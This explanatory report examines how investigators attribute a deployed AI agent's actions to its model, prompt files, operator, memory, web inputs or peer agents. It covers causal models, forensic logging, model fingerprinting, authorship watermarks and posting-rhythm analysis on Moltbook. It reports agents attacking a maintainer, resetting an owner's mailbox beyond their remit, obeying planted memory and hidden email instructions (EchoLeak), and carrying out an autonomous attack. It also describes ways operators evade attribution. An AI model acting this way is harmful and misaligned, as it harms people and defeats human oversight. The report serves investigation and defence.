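# Attributing an AI Agent's Behaviour to Its Model, Prompts, Operator or Environment

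## What a deployed agent consists of and what it means to attribute its behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting the model use tools, keep files and act without a person approving each step. Attributing an agent's behaviour means working out what caused it: the trained model, the text that configures the agent, its operator's instructions, the pages and messages it read, other agents, or several of these together. This became a practical problem early in 2026, when large numbers of people gave agents their own accounts and left them running. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six live agents.

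Suppose that an agent with a forum account publishes an attack on a moderator, by name, an hour after the moderator deleted one of its posts. (In February 2026 a real agent did something much like this to a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library.) All of the following went into the post:

- the weights, which are the trained numbers that make up the model, and with them every habit the model has from training;
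- the system prompt, standing text that comes before everything else the model reads;
- a persona file, a text file on the agent's character and aims, with a line about never backing down;
- messages from the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, who wrote last week that the account should get more attention;
- memory, including a note that an earlier quarrel drew many replies;
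- tools, one of which publishes to the forum without asking anybody;
- the schedule that woke the agent at that hour;
- web pages, here the deletion notice and the moderator's old posts;
- peers, meaning other agents whose output this one reads, two of which had complained about the same moderator.

There is no settled way to group the parts of a deployed agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software between the model and the world it acts on. That software (the loop, the tools, the memory and the schedule) is also called a scaffold.

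The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5's score on a coding test rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when developers ran it in an iterative loop, which put it ahead of GPT-4 answering in one go. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, gives an example that concerns conduct rather than skill. On its release, DeepSeek's R1 model would not criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when users downloaded the weights and ran them independently. CSET concludes that the refusals came from a layer around the model. That conclusion holds only if the two set-ups were otherwise the same, and a hosted service and a home installation can easily differ in their system prompt and sampling settings as well.

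### One turn of the loop

It is easy to see where each item enters in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that Shapira and colleagues used. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* lists three triggers that can start an agent's turn: an incoming message, a "heartbeat" about every 30 minutes, and a scheduled job. On a heartbeat, the model receives a prompt to go through a checklist file and handle anything that needs attention, so the agent can post at four in the morning without a person prompting it at that time. Still, people initiated most of what the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did, and the agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to.

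The scaffold then assembles the text that the model will read. OpenClaw builds a new system prompt for every run, according to its documentation page *System prompt*. Fixed sections on tools, safety and the working directory come first, followed by the contents of the agent's own files: SOUL.md (the persona file), AGENTS.md (operating instructions), USER.md (facts about the user), MEMORY.md (long-term notes) and a few more. The persona file is already in the prompt when the model starts, so the model does not choose to open it. The scaffold also shortens long files, by default to 12,000 characters each and 60,000 in total, so part of a long persona file may never reach the model. Daily notes ordinarily stay on disk until the model calls a tool to search them.

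The model then writes text, often some reasoning (its chain of thought) followed by a call to a tool, such as one that fetches the deletion notice. The weights influence the output at this step, and so does chance, because the software usually samples each piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules, runs it and adds the result to the history. Web pages and peers' posts typically enter the history this way, as the text of a tool result. The loop repeats with the longer history until the model calls the publishing tool or stops.

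The permission rules should be counted among the causes. OpenClaw's prompt contains a short reminder not to bypass oversight, but its documentation describes such reminders as advisory. Only hard controls, such as a required approval, would have kept the post off the forum.

### Parts that change one another

The nine items can affect one another. An OpenClaw agent in its usual configuration can edit its own persona file, memory and operating instructions. If a quarrel the week before led the agent to add the line about never backing down to its persona file, then the quarrel contributed to the post through that line. An investigator who looks only at the file would wrongly blame the operator for writing it.

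Outsiders can also influence an agent through its memory. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a person with no authority over an agent planted a link in its memory to a "constitution" that outsiders could keep editing. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

An agent's past actions also become part of its environment. Another of the six agents read its own earlier messages in a shared chat channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Anyone who attributed those messages to a peer would have looked for an agent that did not exist. A transcript (the full record of what the model read, reasoned, wrote and did) can also suggest links that may not exist. An agent called Mira announced in a chat that it would stop complying with a certain kind of request, but made no lasting record of the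 new policy. OpenClaw agents remember only what is on disk, so the policy could be lost when the session ended.

### Cause, frequency and blame

"Why did the agent do that?" can mean what caused this particular post, how often this kind of set-up produces such posts, or who is to blame. People switch between these questions without noticing, but answering one does not answer the others.

Identifying what caused one event is different from establishing how often such events happen. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) separates claims about single events ("the drought caused the famine") from general ones ("drowsy driving causes crashes") and collects cases where only one of the two holds. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. Drinking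 a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever done it. Similarly, the deletion notice may have set off this post even if the agent responds calmly to 999 such notices in 1,000. And a set-up that produces a hostile post in one run of twenty may have had nothing to do with this one, if the operator typed it word for word. *Agents of Chaos* shows through experiments that certain failures can happen, but expressly does not try to estimate how often.

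Something can also be a cause of the post even if a hostile post would have appeared without it. The encyclopedia's example is a terminally ill patient who is killed by a morphine overdose, though her disease would have killed her anyway. If the operator had a hostile draft ready in case the agent stayed quiet, removing the persona file would have changed little on the forum, but the file could still be a cause of the post that appeared.

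Assigning blame takes more than identifying causes. In the first case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a woman who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account. She approved, and the agent lost access to its owner's mail while the secret stayed recoverable. Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for fault: the woman who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the scaffold, and the provider (the company that supplies the model), whose training left the model open to this sort of pressure. A different choice by any of them might have saved the mailbox, so the causal facts don't rule out any of the five.

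People usually single out one cause among many by appealing to a norm. In a story the encyclopedia retells, Abigail's plant dies because nobody waters it while she is away. One neighbour had promised to water it and another had not, and it sounds natural to say that only the first killed the plant. Likewise, two operators might write the same persona line, with the same effect on both agents, but one runs its agent on a forum that forbids unsupervised bots. People may then single out only that operator's line as a cause.

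### A run as a causal model

Questions about cause and frequency become precise once there is a model of the run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as a sequence:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The state sₖ is everything the model has to go on at step k: the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The action aₖ is what the model then produces, such as a tool call. The observation oₖ is what the tool returns. The outcome y is a score from 0 to 1 that the investigator defines, for example 1 if the run ends in a hostile post and 0 if it does not. Each action is a random draw:

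aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ)

Here π is the model's policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in a given state. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula and labels each piece of the history as user input, thought, tool call, observation or memory. In one of its examples, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund because of a stored memory that refunds had earned high scores. No step had failed, so a search for errors would have found nothing.

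The formula allows only a few kinds of cause for an action. The weights affect it through π. The persona file, the operator's messages, memory, web pages and peers all affect it through sₖ, and the scaffold determines what goes into sₖ and which actions take effect. The rest is chance, since the same model in the same state may attack the moderator on one occasion and drop the matter on the next.

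To find out which of these mattered, an investigator intervenes, setting one factor to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and letting the rest follow. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who sees a low flame may infer that the knob was turned down, but if they force the flame low by other means, the meat comes out rare and the knob stays where it was.

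The notation do(·) marks an intervention. P(y = 1 | do(persona = empty)) is the probability of a hostile post when the investigator blanks the persona file, while P(y = 1 | persona = empty) is the frequency of hostile posts among agents whose file happens to be empty. The two can differ considerably because operators who write combative persona files may well send combative messages too, and comparing agents without intervening mixes the two influences. Shah defines five interventions on a run: redrawing an action from the same model (which changes only the random draw), forcing a particular action, replacing an observation, editing the history, and swapping the model from some step onward.

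An effect can be total or direct. Suppose the line about never backing down also led the agent to search the moderator's old posts, where it found material for its insults. If the investigator blanks the file at the start of the run, both the attitude and the search disappear, and the change in the outcome is the file's total effect. If the investigator keeps the search results in the history and blanks the file only for the last step, any change in the outcome is the file's direct effect. The two can differ a good deal. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too, so their total effect on thrombosis could be zero. Shah's redrawing measures total effects because it also redraws every later step. Isolating a direct effect would require using the same random numbers in both versions of the run, which is hard to arrange once the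 texts diverge.

Whether something counts as a direct cause, and sometimes whether it counts as a cause at all, depends on which steps the investigator includes in the causal model. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that C may cause E in one model but not in a closely related one. They regard this as an advantage because the dispute is then about which model better represents the situation.

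Every effect is also relative to a reference setting, the value against which the investigator compares the factor. In the encyclopedia's example, smoking a pack a day rather than not at all may have caused Paul's lung cancer, but it would be odd to say that smoking one pack rather than two caused it. A persona file may raise the rate of hostile posts compared with an empty file but lower it compared with a harsher one. Likewise, attributing behaviour to the model is incomplete until the investigator specifies which other model it is being compared with.

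### How the model and the prompt can both have done it

Epidemiologists have long dealt with diseases that need more than one cause. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. The same four numbers can describe an imaginary agent if we replace smoking with a model and alcohol with a persona file.

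| Hostile posts per 100 runs | Neutral persona file | Combative persona file |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 3 |
| Suspect model | 4 | 12 |

The agent under investigation has the suspect model and a combative persona file, and produces 12 hostile posts per 100 runs. Swapping in the reference model lowers the rate to 3, so 9 of the 12 posts, or 75%, are attributable to the model. Neutralising the persona file instead lowers it to 4, so 8 of the 12, or 67%, are attributable to the prompt. The shares add up to 142% because some of the posts needed both factors and are counted in both calculations. The two factors interact, since the combative file adds 2 posts per 100 runs with the reference model and 8 with the suspect one. Phenylketonuria is an extreme case of interaction. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes in epidemiology, explains that the disease requires both certain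 genes and a diet high in phenylalanine. Removing either prevents the disease, so each accounts for all of it. Dividing the overlap between two such factors requires a further rule, which cannot be derived from the rates alone.

If switching to the reference model can prevent hostile posts but never provoke them, nine of every twelve hostile posts would not have appeared under that model. But we can't tell from the rates in the table alone whether any particular post, such as the one about the moderator, is one of those nine.

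Rothman and Greenland also show how two honest observers can reach opposite conclusions. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in one strain and calls it genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds white corn, attributes the trait to diet. Like the second farmer, a provider that serves one model to thousands of operators sees that hostile posts depend on the persona file and concludes that prompts are the problem. An operator who tries several models with one persona file will conclude that the model is the problem.

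### Who can see and change what

The methods open to an investigator depend on where the investigator stands.

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, such as the moderator or a journalist | Public posts, their times, any files the operator has published | What the agent reads in public: replies, pages, messages |
| Operator | Prompt files, memory, own messages, and transcripts if the scaffold kept them | All the configuring text, the tools, the schedule, the choice of model |
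| Provider | Requests to the model and its replies, as far as the provider keeps them; the weights and their training | The weights, and the hosted system around them |

An outsider cannot blank the persona file, so the closest they can get is to build a similar agent and experiment on that. The results are evidence about set-ups of that kind and only indirectly about this post. Even building the similar agent requires guesswork. Liu finds that agent systems differ most in ways that are invisible from outside, such as how many permission checks apply to each tool call and whether the system stores runs in a form that anyone can replay.

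An operator can run many experiments easily. OpenClaw has a command that lists how much each file contributes to the prompt, and a setting that changes the model for a single session. But the operator can't always see exactly what the model receives. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its saved prompt snapshots for Codex, OpenAI's agent software, are not exact copies, because Codex can add text afterwards. Shah points out that a hosted model's output also varies, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the provider's machines process together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did reproduce its output exactly. One rerun of a hosted model therefore proves little, and the operator has to compare how often a behaviour occurs over many reruns.

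Some attribution methods need more access to the model than a hosted service may provide. Qian and colleagues score each piece of the history by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the action it took. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights can be downloaded. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that many deployed agents run on closed models that their operators can reach only through an interface. The usual alternatives are to change the input repeatedly and observe the output, or to have another model read the whole transcript.

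A provider can inspect the model's internal computations. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful changes in agents' memories, distinguishes internal attribution, which intervenes on the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes), from external attribution, which intervenes on the model's inputs. Internal methods trace behaviour to components of the model but cannot identify which stored memory triggered it. The provider needs the text the agent read to identify the memory, and may also need the operator's files to learn who wrote it.

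Open weights give an operator some of the access to a model that otherwise only its provider has. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, and two ran on Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could in principle have examined the activations of a copy of Kimi K2.5, but would have had to ask Anthropic to examine those of Claude Opus 4.6.

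## Securing the record and identifying what was running

The operator of the forum agent holds most of the evidence about its post, and some of that evidence can disappear within days. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each step and compared successive copies to find out what traces the agent leaves. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so an operator who responds to an alarming post by restarting the agent two days later will lose the logs from the time of the post. Leaving the agent running also puts evidence at risk, because the agent may rewrite its own memory or persona file at its next heartbeat. The sensible course is to stop the agent and copy the whole disk before restarting it.

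### What to save

The table lists what to copy, roughly in the order in which things tend to vanish.

| Save | Without it, nobody can tell |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, exactly as the model received it | whether a given line reached the model at all, or the scaffold had cut it for length |
| Tool results, including web pages as they then stood | whether something the agent read set off the behaviour |
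| Peers' messages, with senders and times | whether the agent followed other agents or acted first |
| Dated versions of the persona and memory files | who wrote the decisive line, and whether it was there before the event |
| The exact model version | whether a different model, or last month's version of this one, would have acted differently |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | whether the behaviour is typical of this set-up or a rare draw |
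| The operator's messages | whether the operator asked for the post |
| The schedule and its run history | whether a timer or a person started the turn |
| Tool definitions and permission rules | whether the agent had a milder option, and which control would have stopped it |

Much of this list follows *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which matches each kind of record to the causes it can be used to test. The paper recommends that every incident report give the exact model and system version, the temperature and the random seeds, and that developers keep a log of what changed between versions. Its table has no separate entry for a schedule or for other agents' messages, which matter a good deal for an agent that runs unattended on a forum.

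EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot: an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. The public advisories don't contain enough information to determine whether Copilot failed to distinguish the instructions from its user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. That would require the reasoning traces and the intermediate prompts, which Microsoft did not publish.

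### Gaps in the operator's files

OpenClaw does not keep the first item in the table, a full copy of the prompts it assembles. Gruber and Hilgert found a summary of which files went into the prompt, but it can be missing or cover only the latest run.

An investigator can rebuild much of the prompt from other traces. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its configuration, so the last backup before the post shows roughly which settings applied. When the agent reads or edits a file with its tools, the transcript records the text, so the investigator can recover older versions of the persona and memory files. But the transcript doesn't record changes that a person makes to the persona file in a text editor. If the line about never backing down is in the file and complete transcripts contain no edit that added it, the line came from outside the agent's tools, probably from the operator. The transcripts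 won't show when it was added, but dated copies of the file would show whether it was there before the quarrel with the moderator.

Transcripts can also mislead. When an OpenClaw agent hands a task to a subagent, the parent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript under the label "user", so a hasty reader will mistake them for the operator's. In a long session, the scaffold replaces early messages with a summary, after which the model no longer has the originals. The saved reasoning includes only what the provider returns. According to Gruber and Hilgert, the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries of the chain of thought rather than the full text.

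Even a complete set of records is of limited use if the links between them are missing. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 saved runs of agents carrying out simulated banking tasks. The researchers had asked each agent to cite its sources before acting, using short labels such as "in-3". Two language models then read the records to identify which documents the agent had cited. Without the table linking labels to documents, Claude Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that required the table. It was right in 22 of those 26, but only by guessing, and it should have answered that the records were insufficient to identify the source. Anyone who uses a language model to read transcripts and checks only whether its answers are correct will miss this kind of error. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers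 that the records supported.

### What the provider keeps, and for how long

Saving a model's name is easier than saving its version. OpenClaw records the provider and model for each session and any change partway through, but a provider can alter or retire the model behind a name without telling anyone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving set-up that produced it. No such link currently exists, so anyone who tests a hosted model after an incident has to assume it is the same model that acted.

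They illustrate the problem with an invented case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm has logs and prompts, and can show that a suspicious document in its files does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator with only the assistant's outputs can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. In general, the evidence closest to the event is lost soonest, and the provider holds the more durable evidence, which whoever noticed the harm can't access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer a step-by-step workflow for such investigations, but nobody has yet evaluated it on a body of real cases.

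The provider's logs expire too. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. An outsider who wants the records preserved should therefore ask within weeks.

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun's summary, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents. A hobbyist's forum agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the operator runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to ask, so investigators must rely on local logs. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) recommends that makers of software for running models locally offer a single log of model loading, full prompts and responses.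 Each entry could include a hash (a short digest) of the one before, so that an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next. There is still no agreed standard for what an incident report should contain, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists among the field's unanswered questions.

### Naming the model from its output

The moderator has none of these files, but can talk to the agent and compare its writing style with samples from known models. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) automated this comparison in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They built agents from six models and 40 system prompts, then had another model hold ordinary conversations with them on 70 topics, such as customer support and negotiation. This produced 240,000 transcripts, and they knew which model was behind each one.

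Their classifier turns the agent's side of a conversation into a list of numbers, x. The numbers record how often each word and each short run of characters occurs, with less weight on those common to most conversations, along with punctuation rates and message lengths. In training, the classifier learns a set of weights w for each model m. For a new conversation it computes

score(m) = w_m · x + b_m

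where b_m is a constant for that model, and it names the model with the highest score. From a few turns of conversation it named the right model 98% of the time. It was 95% accurate even between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of the same OpenAI model. It needs no trick questions, so an operator who watches the conversation has little reason to become suspicious.

System prompts are much harder to identify. With only two candidate prompts, the same approach was correct 91% of the time, but accuracy fell below 80% when one was a paraphrase of the other. With many candidates, a language model fine-tuned for the task reached only about 63%. The approach also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for every combination of model and prompt, which is impractical when operators can rewrite their prompts daily.

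White and colleagues therefore asked an easier question, whether two conversations come from the same agent. They trained a second kind of classifier, which reads both conversations together and outputs a score, on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. In every non-matching pair, the two agents shared a model and differed only in their prompt. The classifier reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.768, meaning that a randomly chosen matching pair would score higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 50 conversations per agent, the AUC rose to 0.943, but a moderator will rarely have that many from one troublesome agent.

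The matching also worked outside the laboratory, with an AUC of 0.867 on five airlines' chatbots when names and flight details were disguised. On suspected scammers' messages, the AUC was initially 0.96, but this was inflated because scammers reuse their scripts. It fell to 0.81 after the researchers removed repeated messages. They could not check the 98% figure for naming models outside the laboratory because real operators do not disclose which model they use.

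Some agents leave no prose, only clicks and keystrokes. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model underlying a web-browsing agent from its sequence of interface events. The macro-F1 score was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Macro-F1 balances missed and false identifications and averages the result over the models, and a perfect score is 1. A single visit to a forum may well produce too few events for a useful answer.

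### How identification goes wrong

A classifier can only identify models it was trained on. White and colleagues trained theirs on two GPT-OSS models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-3.1-8B and a small Qwen model. Neither of the models behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos* is among them, so the classifier would have misidentified all six agents. It will also misidentify any model released after its training, unless the classifier's makers add a "none of these" answer and test that it works. Matching pairs of conversations is less affected because it compares agents without naming them. Its AUC was still 0.75 on three models absent from its training.

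Operators can also switch an agent's model between sessions, so posts from one account may come from several models. If they do, pooling the posts to get more text will make the result less clear. It is safer to classify each post separately, or to compare early posts with late ones to look for a change.

Fine-tuning can also change the habits of wording that the classifier relies on, and the six models included no fine-tuned copies. Comparing weights can test whether one model derives from another, but an outsider does not have the weights.

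A persona file that specifies short, blunt sentences directly changes the message lengths and punctuation that the classifier counts. The 98% figure comes from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data for testing. The test conversations therefore came from the same pool of prompts as the training conversations, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar persona. An operator can also have a second model reword each message. In White and colleagues' tests, rewording lowered the AUC for matching pairs by about 0.10, although using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94.

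Even a classifier with 98% accuracy can produce many false matches in a large population. Suppose that two million of Moltbook's registered agents are active and that 1%, or 20,000, run on the model the moderator suspects. Suppose also that the classifier correctly identifies 98% of the agents on each model, and that whenever it misidentifies an agent on another model, it attributes that agent to the suspect model.

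- Of the 20,000 agents that do run on the suspect model, it correctly flags 19,600.
- Of the 1,980,000 others, it wrongly flags 2%, or 39,600.

In the worst case, only 19,600 of the 59,200 flagged agents, about 33%, run on the suspect model. If the errors were spread evenly over five wrong names, there would be 7,920 false matches, and about 71% of the matches would be correct. Investigators can reduce the number of false matches by first narrowing the field by other means. Among 50 accounts that posted in the moderator's forum during the hour in question, there would be about one false match in the worst case.

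**Even if the moderator does all this and correctly names the model, that doesn't show that the model caused the post.** On the same numbers, 20,000 agents run on that model, and nearly all of them may leave moderators alone. If hostile posts were more common on that model than on others, the reason might be that operators who want a combative agent prefer it. Knowing the name, the investigator can start from that model, but still has to compare it with another in the same circumstances before attributing the post to it.

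### Who wrote which part of a joint text

Several agents may have worked on one post, with one drafting, another adding material and a third editing. If the transcripts are gone, only the finished text is left. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose marking each agent's contribution as the agent writes it. Each agent has a secret key. Before the model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), the software slightly shifts the model's scores for all possible tokens, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text. An auditor who holds all the keys can later compute, for every agent a and every position t in the text,

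f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ xⱼ(a), summed over the w tokens that start at position t

where xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern. The researchers used windows of w = 64 tokens. The average stays high for the true author and close to zero for the others, so a change of leader marks the boundary between two authors.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, dividing the same texts by author without keys, assigned 19–32% correctly, not far above chance. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the keys, because a statistical method that compares passages with typical text from each agent, also without keys, reached 73–77%.

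Nian and colleagues also measured how much unknown authorship hampers an investigation. On a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, a language model identified the responsible agent in 54% of cases when the transcripts included the agents' names, but in only 4% when the names were removed. Adding names recovered from the keys raised this to 24%.

The method works only if every operator has installed the keys beforehand, and strangers running agents on a public forum will not have done so. Heavy rewriting also weakens the signal. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points. The keys also identify only which agent produced the words. If the first agent told the third to write the insult, the text would still carry the third agent's mark.

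### Finding the account behind an agent

Many operators share each hosted model, so the moderator can't tell whose agent it was from the model alone. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Who Owns This Agent?*. They call it agent attribution, which means finding the operator who deployed an agent, given an observed interaction. The moderator knows what the agent posted and when, but not which account paid for the model calls. The provider has logs that link each call to an account, but no efficient way to find the relevant session among all those running at the time.

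In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations were linked.

The proposed protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, for example a made-up reference number in a reply to its post.
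2. It notes when the agent read the marker.
3. It asks each provider to search its logged model inputs from a short period around that time.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions, and either contacts or suspends the account holders itself or passes the results back.

Existing text can serve as the marker if it is long enough and unique within the period. In the forum case, the wording of the deletion notice might work. But other agents could have read the same notice, so the search might return several agents, only one of which wrote the post.

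When nothing altered the input on its way to the model, the researchers recovered every code they had placed in conversations and server responses as an exact marker. Ordinary summarising or speech recognition can destroy such a code, and so can an operator who filters the agent's input. For those cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a speaker's tone together with the topic and style of the message. They plant k features, and the provider reports a match if it finds at least m of them.

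In conversations with k = 5 and m = 3, this found 96.4% of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. Automatically rephrasing all input reduced the detection rate to 83%. The rate fell to 19% against an operator who knew the full list of possible features, though in a related test that kind of rewriting also removed over a quarter of the names and numbers the agent needed. With k = 9 and m = 6, false matches fell to 0.2%, but the provider missed a fifth of the marked conversations. If 100,000 sessions were active in the search period, a 0.2% rate would still produce 200 false matches, so the result is a list for people to review, not proof against any one account.

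The protocol does not cover models that operators run on their own machines, and it cannot work where a provider stores nothing. It also requires that the agent still be reading input, or that its earlier input be distinctive enough to search for. When it succeeds, it identifies the account that made the model calls. The account holder may have dictated the post or been asleep when it appeared, and the timing of the agent's activity can help show which.

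## Telling the operator's part from the agent's own

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents were writing about their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Fortune (2026) reported particular alarm over agents that seemed to want encrypted channels that humans couldn't read. But each of these agents had an operator who could have told it what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own posts from posts their operators had directed, mainly by their timing.

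Researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and learned from it that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The news site 404 Media found that the open database also let anyone post as any agent, so some posts may not have come from agents.

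### Measuring the rhythm of posts

An agent that wakes on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. A person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it, which breaks the rhythm. Li measures evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Take two invented agents that have each posted five times, leaving four gaps, in minutes:

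- Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the CoV is 0.02.
- Gaps of 5, 90, 12 and 240 have a mean of 86.75 and a standard deviation of 94.6, so the CoV is 1.09.

Dividing by the mean makes an agent that posts every half hour comparable with one that posts every six hours. Li classes agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided. The calculation requires at least five posts and ignores comments because agents often comment in reaction to something.

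The second version of Li's paper covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted five times or more. The paper classifies 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between. The human-influenced group consists of 5,387 agents, fewer than a tenth of those in the data, that posted at very uneven times. The 54.8% does not measure the share of Moltbook that humans wrote.

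### Other causes of an uneven rhythm

The philosopher Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that posting exactly on the half hour, day and night, for a week points to automation, but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove that a person was involved. An agent can wake between heartbeats when another agent mentions it. The site may limit how often it can post, so it has to retry later. Its owner may close the laptop or run out of credit with the provider. An agent that wakes on time may also find nothing worth posting.

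These causes can have a large effect on the coefficient of variation (CoV). Suppose an agent wakes exactly every 30 minutes and each time posts with probability p, independently of what it did before. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). If it posts on one wake-up in ten, its CoV is about 0.95. To get below 0.5 and be classed as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three wake-ups in four. An agent that posts only occasionally will therefore rarely be classed as autonomous, even if its operator never intervenes.

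Interruptions have an even larger effect. If an agent posts every half hour but its owner shuts the laptop for eight hours each night, its CoV is 1.77, which counts as human-influenced under Li's thresholds. Li's data also include an outage of about two days, when Moltbook went offline for everybody. Li reports discarding gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing this one. If Li kept it, an agent that posted every four hours for ten days, with a 44-hour break for the outage, would have a CoV of about 1.1 and would also count as human-influenced.

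*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found many agents that were both irregular in their timing and clearly automated. Of the 100 most active agents still running after 40 days, 99 had irregular timing, with a CoV well above 0.7, but their median gaps were under four minutes. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by idle spells. The figures combine posts with comments, which Li deliberately avoids, so they don't show that Li misclassified any particular agent. But they make it hard to treat irregular timing in general as a sign of a human.

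The schedule can also change without any action by the operator. Li assumes that agents check Moltbook every four hours or more, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report a default of 30 minutes. They also found six changes to the site's instruction files over the 40 days. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook download one of these files at each check and follow it, so the site can change the schedules of thousands of agents at once.

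A person who disturbs the timing may still have no influence on the content. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied its own agents on Moltbook, which were scheduled to wake every 20 minutes. When a session hit a resource or rate limit, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes more or less often than scheduled. This would raise an agent's CoV, but restarting a session gives the agent no instructions about what to write.

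### Regular timing and the choice of content

Regular timing is also weak evidence that an agent chose its own topics. Li acknowledges that an operator could have an agent post promotional material on a regular heartbeat. The operator could write an advertising campaign into the persona file and leave the rest to the timer. The site can suggest topics too. Moltbook's instruction file encouraged agents to share something they had helped their human with, and many of them did.

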